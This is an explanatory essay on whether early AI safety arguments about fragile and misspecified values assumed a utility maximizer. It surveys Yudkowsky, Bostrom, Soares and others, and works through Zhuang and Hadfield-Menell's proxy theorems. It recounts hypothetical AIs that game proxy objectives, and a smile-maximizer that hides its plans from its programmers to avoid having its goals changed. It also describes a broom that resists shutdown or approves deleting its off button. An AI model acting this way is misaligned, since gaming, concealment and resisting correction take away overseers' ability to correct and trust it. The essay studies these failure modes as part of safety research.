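# Did worries about fragile and misspecified values depend on maximizing a utility function?

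## What do the fragility and specification arguments claim?

The fragility and specification arguments are connected arguments in AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. The fragility argument is that a future shaped by values slightly different from human ones could be worth almost nothing by human standards. The specification argument is that human values are extremely hard to put into a form that a machine can use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to develop both. The two arguments formed much of the early case that a superintelligent machine could be disastrous even if its builders meant well.

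That early case usually featured a machine that maximizes something. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described the danger from maximizers as the main thesis on which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the field. Ngo added that the researchers Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah had since disputed whether this kind of maximization was relevant. If the arguments depend on a maximizer, they may have little bearing on AI systems that work differently.

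### Utility functions, argmax and proxies

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard approach is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains.

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

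A lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200 has an expected utility of 50 + 90 + 40 = 180 for someone whose utility equals the number of dollars. An expected utility maximizer calculates this sum for every available option and chooses the option with the highest total. Mathematicians call this last step argmax, and it gives the option itself, while the maximum is that option's total.

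Trouble can start when an agent maximizes a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what is really wanted. From 2004 the British government paid general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) for making sure that patients could see a GP within 48 hours. The government wanted good access to doctors, and the 48-hour figure was its proxy. A gap between the proxy and the real goal is normal. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on hospital targets in New Zealand, points out that a six-hour limit in emergency departments exists to prevent overlong waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait.

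*Patient experience of access to primary care* (Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves, 2010) reports that many practices trying to meet the 48-hour target cut the number of appointments patients could book in advance. Some let patients book no more than 48 hours ahead. Tony Blair, then prime minister, faced public questions about this, according to *Improving access for patients* (Meade and Brown, 2006).

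Suppose a medical practice has 100 appointments a week, and its manager is scored on the percentage of short-notice callers who are seen in time. Holding back 60 appointments for these callers gets 90% of them seen in time and leaves 40 for people who plan ahead, which may be roughly what the patients would choose. Holding back all 100 raises the score to 100%. A manager who took the argmax of the score, meaning the option that scores highest, would abolish advance booking, because the score doesn't include patients who plan ahead.

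Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. AI safety researchers usually call it overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy so far that it stops tracking the goal it represents, or that optimizing it further harms that goal.

Real practices mostly stopped well short of maximizing the target measure. Meade and Brown surveyed the west of Northern Ireland and found that 53 of the 54 practices with bookable appointments still let patients book more than two days ahead, though they acknowledged that managers might have overstated their flexibility. In England, the government responded to the side effect by rewarding advance booking as well. Kontopantelis and colleagues report that in the 2007/8 national survey, 86.2% of patients who had tried to get a quick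 appointment succeeded, compared with 76.0% of those who had tried to book further ahead. It is unclear how much of that gap the target caused. At worst, patients lost some of what they wanted, and the people who had set the target could see the loss and change the target. The fragility argument is about an optimizer that pursues its target much harder, when nobody can revise that target.

### Losing a single value

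The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile*, from January 2009. Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals.

The post opens with the objection that a broad-minded reader might be content to let alien minds run the galaxy, since those minds would find value in their own goals. Yudkowsky does not object to strange beings pursuing pleasures no human could understand, and he would count that as success. But he argues that a future will be both strange and wonderful only if something in it wants wonderful things, and that most other goal systems would produce a dull one.

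Yudkowsky then imagines removing one piece from an almost complete copy of human values. In the main example, the piece is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with nearly everything else intact might find a single highly optimized experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. In the second example, a mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In the third, a mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last case is possible.

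The claim that follows has limits. Not every single loss would empty the future of worth, but more than one possible single loss would.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not correct such an obvious mistake, because it is a mistake only by human standards. An agent whose utility function counts paperclips has no reason to rewrite that function, because rewriting it would lead to fewer paperclips. A clever mind also need not get bored. Any agent with untested options needs to explore a little, in case one of them is better than its current favourite. But according to Yudkowsky, most possible expected utility maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient and then exploit the best option they had found indefinitely. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to an accident of evolution.

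The post does not give a complete argument. Yudkowsky writes that it relies on three quarters of his earlier posts and that it will "just deliver the conclusion". The boredom example also depends on more than a missing value, since a person who never tires of the same breakfast is short of boredom too, and nothing terrible follows. For the bad outcome, the mind must also control everything within reach, rank one experience above all others, and spend all its resources on that experience instead of on a spread of good ones.

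The comparison most often attached to the argument came four years later, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). It says that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him. The comparison illustrates the claim but gives no reason to believe it. Phone companies assign numbers arbitrarily, so neighbouring numbers lead to unrelated people. Many other things get only slightly worse when they are slightly wrong, such as a cake made with nine tenths of the sugar. People dispute whether human values are more like the phone number or the cake, and the answer depends on what "90% right" measures, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since tried to make more exact.

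### Four claims that often travel together

Discussions of these arguments tend to run together four claims that can be true or false separately:

- **Complexity of value:** no short rule captures what humans value.
- **Value fragility:** a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless by human standards.
- **The difficulty of value specification:** it is hard to produce a usable function or procedure that tells good outcomes from bad ones as humans would.
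- **The motivation problem:** it is hard to make an AI pursue the intended values, as opposed to merely knowing or stating them.

MIRI stated the complexity claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. To make the claim intuitive, Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues against reducing the list to happiness, even though freedom tends to make people happier. He says a weak happiness optimizer might give people a little more freedom, but a powerful one would find a better way to increase happiness, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. There is also a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no much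 shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than 1,000-byte strings. This makes complexity a reasonable starting expectation for human values, though they are not a string drawn at random.

Complexity alone would not be alarming. Suppose the good consists of fifty separate things whose values add up, each worth 2% of the total. The full description would be long, but an AI that omitted one item would still deliver about 98% of the possible value. If people could also teach the list by example, and the AI reliably acted on what it learned, the complexity claim would hold and the other three would fail.

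The fragility claim is that a slightly wrong description of what is valuable could lose most or all of the value. Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, and suggests that an AI with only 950 of those bytes might create 0% of the value rather than 95%, for example because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, philosophers at the research organisation Forethought, in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), models the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, so one low score can remove most of the value. Six factors scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. If each factor is instead a random draw, the expected average is 0.5 however many factors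 there are, while the expected product is 2⁻ᴺ for N factors, or about 0.03 for five.

That model contains no AI and no maximizer. The fragility comes entirely from multiplying the factors together. An optimizer might add a reason for the neglected factor to end up near zero, instead of wherever chance leaves it. The essay also shows that simple values can be fragile. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest sum of wellbeing, can be stated in one sentence, yet by its standard a vast civilization of the wrong kind of beings is worth next to nothing. If that view were correct, everyone could recognize wellbeing, and machines readily adopted whatever goal people gave them, only the fragility claim would be true.

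Value specification is the practical problem of producing a description of human values. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an imagined exchange with an AI about worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another, a human living in a perfect simulation. Each correction adds something the earlier answers did not imply, such as the wish for one's relationships to be real. Yudkowsky concludes that coding the idea by hand would be at least as hard as coding a formal rule for recognizing pictures of cats, which he considers impossible.

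The comparison with cats suggests a way around the problem, since programs now learn to recognize cats from labelled pictures. Yudkowsky's complexity thesis covers only an AI that must be complete when its builders finish it, without looking at humans any further. In 2013, MIRI was already recommending an alternative that Bostrom called indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, instead of being given a list of good things. So complex values need not be hard to specify if a fairly short instruction can refer the AI to the humans who hold them. But Yudkowsky also notes a weakness of learning, which is that the examples may never distinguish between two readings of some small part of the values. If values are fragile, that part could matter enormously.

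Even simple values can be hard to specify. Yudkowsky considers a very short program that picks out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one yields a species like ours, but running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mean creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species. If that were the only way to identify the right values, specification would fail even if slightly wrong values did little harm and AIs pursued whatever values they were given.

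*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* lists motivation as a separate problem, which Ngo calls the target loading problem. It would remain even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent agent to do. *Complexity of value*, an older wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains how an agent can know what is moral without being motivated by it. A paperclip maximizer can hold correct beliefs about morality but act on its belief about which action leads to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky similarly warned against taking comfort from an AI that produces correct moral answers, since it may only have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

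The motivation problem could arise even if humans wanted only diamonds. That goal is easy to state and check, and slightly flawed diamonds would be nearly as good. But training could still produce a machine that sought its builders' approval, or something else that went along with diamonds during training, instead of diamonds.

### Three meanings of argmax

It is hard to say which of the four claims need an agent that takes the argmax of an explicit function, because people who say that an AI "maximizes a utility function" can mean at least three things.

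They may mean that the system contains an explicit objective, a function that it consults to score outcomes. Decision theorists have proved something weaker, that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, then some utility function exists whose expected value those preferences maximize. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 version has four conditions: the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two options does not change which one it prefers. The theorem does not show that the agent contains the utility function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some theorists take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, and others treat it as a convenient summary of the preferences. On the second reading, an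 agent can count as a utility maximizer without containing an explicit objective.

Or they may mean exhaustive search, the literal sense of argmax, in which the agent considers every available option and picks the one that scores highest, however odd it is. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, which in *Value is Fragile* "just chooses whichever action leads to the greatest number of paperclips", fits this description. No physical machine could examine every action open to it in the real world, so a real search can at most approach this limit.

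The loosest sense is very strong optimization of any kind. Yudkowsky proposed a way to quantify it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post of 2008. Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one that came about, and divide by the total number. The base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction is the optimization power in bits:

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

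*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has achieved log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation. An outcome in the top millionth takes about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth about 40. The formula doesn't include the agent's method or number of attempts. The result depends on how one counts the outcomes, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems.

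Something can fit some of these senses and not others. A noughts-and-crosses program has an explicit objective and can search every line of play, but it steers nothing outside a nine-square grid. A practice manager with a 48-hour target also has an explicit objective, but tries only three or four ideas. Natural selection produced eyes without a written objective or foresight.

Complexity of value is a claim about what humans care about, so its truth doesn't depend on whether agents of any of these kinds exist. The specification claim is also mostly independent of them, although how exact a description has to be depends on what the machine does with it. The motivation problem requires an AI that pursues something, which is a weaker condition than maximizing in any of the three senses. Only fragility has optimization in its definition. If strong optimization of any kind is enough to bring about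 the future of the single replayed experience, then removing the explicit utility function from an AI offers little protection. If that future requires an exhaustive search for the top score on a written objective, an AI that never runs such a search could have somewhat wrong values and still leave much of what people care about intact.

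## What kind of optimizer did the early texts assume?

Seven texts from 2007 to 2017 contain most of the classic argument. Nearly all describe a machine that searches for outcomes that score high on some objective, but their authors disagree about how thorough the search is. Some authors trace the problem to people giving the machine the wrong objective, while others worry that the machine will not be guided by what people meant.

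### The Outcome Pump

The oldest of the seven, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), tells a story about someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photo and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user reaches for an emergency button that signals regret, but the pump also favours futures in which nobody presses it, and a burning beam kills the user first. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

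Yudkowsky's diagnosis is "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." The user wanted the mother alive, but also healthy and not traumatized, and would have accepted the death of the family dog to achieve this. Nobody can predict which of these preferences will matter in a given rescue, so Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality". The difficulty here lies in the objective, because the pump has no attitudes of its own and favours only the outcomes its settings favour. But the story's moral also concerns what the genie values, since Yudkowsky writes that the only safe genie is one that "shares all your judgment criteria".

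The pump does not take an argmax. Each outcome x has an ordinary probability P(x) and a reset probability r(x), and the chance of ending up with it follows from both:

final chance of x ∝ P(x) × (1 − r(x))

In Yudkowsky's example, a pump that resets with 99% probability on heads and 1% on tails makes a fair coin come up tails at odds of 99 to 1. If a rescue by firefighters is a million times more likely than a gas explosion, the same formula makes the pump likelier to blow up the building only if its settings favour the explosion by more than a million to one. With weaker settings, it would usually bring the fire brigade, so even in this story the catastrophe depends on how strongly the settings favour one outcome over another. Yudkowsky does have strongly skewed settings in mind, because he says the user can obtain an outcome that tends to be "as high as possible in the future function".

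In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the post, objecting that people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that its point is how much information human values contain, which matters for what an AI would have to want. The 2007 text supports him. The pump understands nothing, so its failures can't be evidence about how well a clever machine would understand human values.

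But one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser, did use the pump to describe AI. In *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), a page for newcomers, he wrote that it is more accurate to imagine an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump than as a "super-butler". He also wrote that a mind that hadn't evolved alongside humans "wouldn't know what not to do". A newcomer could reasonably have read that as a prediction about what AIs would fail to understand.

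### A golem and a genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) replaced "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. In a footnote, they set aside the reinforcement learning agents of the time, which maximize a reward signal, in favour of "a future AI goal architecture realized by a utility function". Of the seven texts, this one comes closest to forecasting that future AI would maximize a utility function.

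Muehlhauser and Helm's main thought experiment is a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. The genie says it will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever consistent moral principles people have prepared. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. A machine told to minimize human suffering would painlessly kill everybody. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because their existing desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't predict exactly what such a machine would do.

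Once the genie has its moral code, it will enforce the code forever, even against its own earlier desires. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore assume that the motivation problem has been solved, and treat finding principles worth enforcing as the whole difficulty. They also stipulate that the genie is literal-minded and recognizes only precise specifications. Their examples wouldn't apply to an equally powerful genie that interpreted loose instructions as people intended. Their objection to machines that follow rules doesn't require a maximizer, because rules conflict or fail to cover a case no matter how strongly the machine optimizes.

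Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (September 2013) accepts that a superintelligence could work out what people meant, but argues that this understanding would come too late. It was a reply to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to be dangerous. Bensinger's reason was that programmers have to write the utility function of a "seed" AI, the early version that then improves itself, before any machine is clever enough to help them write it. In a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the programmers' imperfect understanding goes on driving the AI's actions "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". Telling the seed to become friendly once it understands friendliness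 doesn't help, because somebody has to code that instruction too.

In Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", the genie cares completely about the function it received and maximizes it. As Barnett points out, this is nearly the opposite of what the title suggests, which is an AI that knows its orders and ignores them. The genie doesn't care about the intentions behind the function because nobody managed to write that concern into it. On this account, a wrong objective and an uncaring AI are the same failure. They would be separate failures if an AI ended up with a different goal from the one its programmers wrote, a possibility that Soares took up later.

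### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) sets up the problem in the "framework of a utility-maximizing agent". He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a function that scores possible worlds by the happiness in them. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts only postpones the work, since the definition must end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

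When a goal's definition fails to capture what was intended, the result can be what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies the stated goal in a way its programmers never foresaw and would hate. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the example of an AI that people ask to make them smile, and that does so by acting directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry. Bostrom considers the objection that so clever an AI would know what they meant. He answers, much as Bensinger does, that the AI would know, but its goal is still to produce smiles. Bostrom also considered alternatives to hand-coding. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, notes that Bostrom agrees people can't wire in a complex final goal beforehand and that the AI would have to learn it.

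Bostrom also considered whether a modest goal would be safer, using the example of an AI whose only aim is to make exactly ten paperclips. Suppose that after it seems to have made them, the AI is 99.99% sure it succeeded, and building a better counting machine would make it 99.999% sure. Building the machine would raise its expected utility by 0.00009. If nothing else appears in its utility function, even that tiny gain is reason enough to build the machine, and the same is true of each further gain, so the AI turns ever more resources into equipment for checking. The goal is limited and may be specified accurately, but maximizing expected utility removes the protection that a small goal seemed to offer.

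Grace suggested that an AI with a short time horizon, or with goals that take few resources to fulfil, should find large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile. She also asked readers to look for better ways to specify limited goals, so that one could ask for ten paperclips without the AI devoting the universe to them.

### Learning what to value

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), a MIRI technical report that became a paper in 2016, describes a machine that performs nearly a full argmax. The machine builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and will "execute the action leading to the best outcome".

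To show how this can go wrong, Soares uses a proposal that the AI researcher Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later acknowledged was flawed. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building an AI to bring about as much recognized happiness as possible. Soares argues that the AI would mass-produce cheap animatronic puppets. He considers three quantities: how many human-shaped objects look happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary life nearly all such objects are people, so the quantities are correlated. But Hibbard's score depends only on the number. Seven tonnes of material is enough for a hundred 70-kilogram adults or seven million one-gram puppets, so an AI maximizing the count would make the puppets.

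Soares compares this with a theorem in linear programming, which says that a best-scoring option always lies at a corner of the region of possibilities. He is right to claim only that the reasons are "intuitively similar", because the theorem covers linear objectives, and other objectives can have their maximum in the middle of the region. His example doesn't need the theorem, because the AI sacrifices something that its score leaves out, as the practice manager does by abolishing advance booking. Adding requirements to the goal doesn't prevent this. If the programmers insist on real humans, the AI can drug those humans, and if the programmers forbid drugs, it can manipulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

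Soares's remedy is to have the machine learn values from labelled examples, as programs learn to recognize cats, though he doubts that this would be straightforward. He retells a parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. All the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, so the program learned to detect brightness. Similarly, a value-learning program might rate smiling puppets highly if its examples included happy people and suffering people but no such puppets. Worse, if the machine already did so, it might remove its own learning mechanism before new examples could lower the rating.

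These passages put the difficulty in the objective, but the report's opening describes a problem of motivation. Soares writes there that even a system able to work out its designers' intentions "is not compelled to act accordingly", just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. He wrote this years before language models made the distinction between understanding intentions and acting on them pressing. The specification problem remained, though. As Barnett notes, Soares wrote in the 2016 version that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

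In a footnote to the 2015 report, Soares asks why one shouldn't build a "limited optimization" system that "doesn't push so hard in whatever direction it moves". He calls this a promising avenue and leaves it for other work.

### Filling a cauldron

The best-known example of the maximizer comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Yudkowsky used the scene in a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and Soares used it in a talk at Google that MIRI published in April 2017. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of the Google talk, Soares writes the broom's program out. The broom has a score:

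U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

It then chooses an action a from the available set A:

sorta-argmax over a in A of E[U(broom) | a]

E[U(broom) | a] is the score the broom expects if it takes action a. Soares says "sorta" because the broom may not have time to evaluate every action and only has to find one that scores as high as its resources allow. So his argument requires an explicit objective and a strong, though not necessarily exhaustive, search.

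The broom's score leaves out nearly everything else that Mickey cares about. Soares's fuller version subtracts 10 points if the workshop floods and a million if someone dies, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. The program also tries to maximize its expected score. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, and another bucket would make it 99.95% sure, with a 1% risk of a flood. The bucket would raise the broom's expected score by 0.0005, so the broom pours. Mickey would stop, because his score also subtracts 0.1 for the risk of a flood. Soares concludes that maximizing expected utility makes the goal open-ended, so that "even small errors in the system's objective function will blow up". No other sentence in the seven texts ties fragility so directly to maximization.

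Mickey cannot easily switch the broom off, because being off would lower its expected score. Soares considers giving the broom a second goal, to suspend itself when someone presses a button. The broom then has a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it, depending on which goal is easier to achieve. If the two goals are balanced so that the broom gains nothing by doing either, it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and will approve an update that deletes the button from its code.

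In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript of his talk, Yudkowsky says that the broom's crude score might do little harm if the only possible results were a full cauldron and an empty one, because the result people wanted would still score highest. The problem arises when the machine can do more, and a result people don't want can score higher. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a fable, "not intended to be the most likely outcome", about an AI that programmers build to maximize smiles. While it is weak, it gets smiles by making people happy. When it grows more capable, it thinks of giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. Later it thinks of making brains produce their own opiates, and hides the plan because the programmers would change its utility function. Eventually it covers galaxies in microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky calls the tendency towards such extremes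 edge instantiation.

Throughout the fable, the AI pursues the function its programmers gave it. The talk's abstract has the same emphasis. Yudkowsky (2016) asks in *The AI Alignment Problem* whether people who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. He assumes the agent will adopt the preferences people specify, but still treats the task as hard.

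Soares puts more weight on whether an AI would adopt human concepts as its objective. Like the paperclip maximizer with correct beliefs about morality, his AI can understand these concepts without adopting them. His main example is evolution, which optimized humans only for genetic fitness but produced creatures that value love, justice and good food for their own sake. Training a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps to improve its score, might similarly produce an AI whose goal matches the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere, even if nobody wrote a wrong objective.

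In the same talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good value-learning process and making sure that the "sorta-argmax process is correctly hooked up to the resultant objective function". His statement covers both specification and motivation, which is evidence against the claim that the early writers worried about only one of them.

### Alternatives to the hard maximizer

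MIRI's researchers also looked for machines that would do less damage with a wrong objective. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky considers subtracting a penalty for the broom's impact on the world. If the penalty counts every object the broom affects, it fails once the broom learns about gravity, because moving anything affects everything else very slightly. If it instead measures how far all particles end up from where they would have been had the broom done nothing, an AI that cured a patient's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

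Research continued despite these failures. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective, and designing systems that avoid harm even when the objective does not quite match what the designer intended. In a footnote to the Google talk, Soares lists some of the research problems in that agenda, including mild optimization, which he describes as "don't try too hard". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, likewise has separate sections on error-tolerant designs and value specification. People who thought that every capable AI must be a hard maximizer would have had little reason to study mild optimization.

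### Why reason about a maximizer?

The early texts did not treat the maximizer simply as a forecast of how AI would be built. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant explaining MIRI's approach says that the easiest route to human-level AI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The participant adds that such a system would look very different from one designed for safety from the start. Soares's warning about gradient descent also concerns an AI whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand.

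A better explanation for much of the work is that it simplified the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares liked to ask whether they could solve a problem with unlimited computing power. They took chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and 47 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't say how to build a safe AI even with an unlimited computer, they are confused about the problem itself, and faster machines won't help. With unlimited computing power, the natural program to write down is one that searches every possibility.

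More search makes a chess program better at winning, which is what its makers want, but it might make a cauldron program worse at what its makers want, because the program finds plans that cause floods. A danger that appears with unlimited search may therefore be partly a product of that simplification, so one has to check whether it remains when search is limited. Soares tries to show that it does with his "sorta-argmax".

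Yudkowsky also thought that sufficiently capable agents would come to resemble utility maximizers, whatever their design. In the Stanford talk, he argued for this from coherence. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying to travel in a circle. Someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, can end up paying a penny to switch gambles and another to switch back. Agents advanced enough to avoid such losses, according to Yudkowsky, "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". He said that this justified discussing future AI in terms of utility functions instead of particular learning methods. But the argument doesn't limit what the utility function can depend on. A broom that pours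 until the cauldron looks full and then stops avoids these losses without flooding the workshop, and it counts as a perfect maximizer of a function that gives 1 point for doing exactly that. To conclude from coherence that an AI would flood the workshop, one must also assume that its utility depends mainly on results such as a full cauldron, and very little on how it brings them about.

| Text | How does the machine choose? | Wrong objective, or an AI that does not care? |
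|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007 | A device, not an AI, makes high-scoring outcomes more likely | Wrong objective, though a safe genie would have to share the user's values |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | A very powerful machine maximizes a utility function | Wrong objective; the genie enforces whatever code it receives |
| Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, 2013 | A self-improving AI maximizes the function its programmers wrote | Both; the AI ignores intentions because its objective leaves them out |
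| Bostrom, 2014 | An agent maximizes expected utility | Wrong objective; the AI may understand what people meant but has another goal |
| Soares, *The Value Learning Problem*, 2015–16 | The AI takes the action with the best-rated outcome | Both; understanding intentions does not compel the AI to act on them |
| Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, 2016 | An advanced agent behaves as if maximizing a utility function | Mostly wrong objective, which does more harm as the AI's options grow |
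| Soares's Google talk, 2017 | "Sorta-argmax": a strong search that need not be exhaustive | Both; training may also produce a goal that nobody wrote |

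## When does maximizing a slightly wrong objective end in disaster?

Soares's claim that maximization turns small errors into large ones is partly mathematical, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. In the best-known attempt, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a machine that maximizes its objective and ask when the people who set that objective end up worse off.

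### An objective that leaves something out

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's utility U(s) increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also increases with each attribute. Attribute i can't fall below a lower bound bᵢ. People can't describe everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

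Theorem 1 concerns what happens to the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the world settles into a final state s*, all of them end up at their lower bounds:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has maximized the proxy while an omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. The robot could reduce that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not maximized it. The practice manager who abolishes advance booking follows the same reasoning.

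How much this matters depends on what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. In the simulation, whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

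If no attribute can go below zero, the best allocation is 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. A robot that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.07 and leaves the other two at zero, which reduces true utility to 14.1, a loss of 29%. In general, a robot whose proxy adds up J of the L attributes keeps a fraction √(J/L) of the best possible sum. If people cared about a hundred attributes and the proxy left out one, they would lose only about 0.5%.

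But suppose that true utility is the product of the attributes, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model. The best allocation is still 5 each, worth 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. The robot behaves just as it did when true utility was the sum, but its allocation is now worth zero. Leaving out one attribute in a hundred would also reduce the value to zero.

An outcome 29% worse than the best possible one may be no worse than deploying no agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theoretical work on misspecified objectives often blurs this difference. Their baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Falling below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They therefore measure how far the result falls from the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human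 preferences. The maximizer's 14.1 is a modest decline if the recommendation system starts with attributes of 2, 2, 6 and 6, which sum to 16, but a large improvement if all four start at 1.

### When is there no limit to the loss?

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. It concerns the set of states that are affordable and at least as good as some level u:

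{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this set to be compact for every u. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level u, however low, the robot will eventually push true utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

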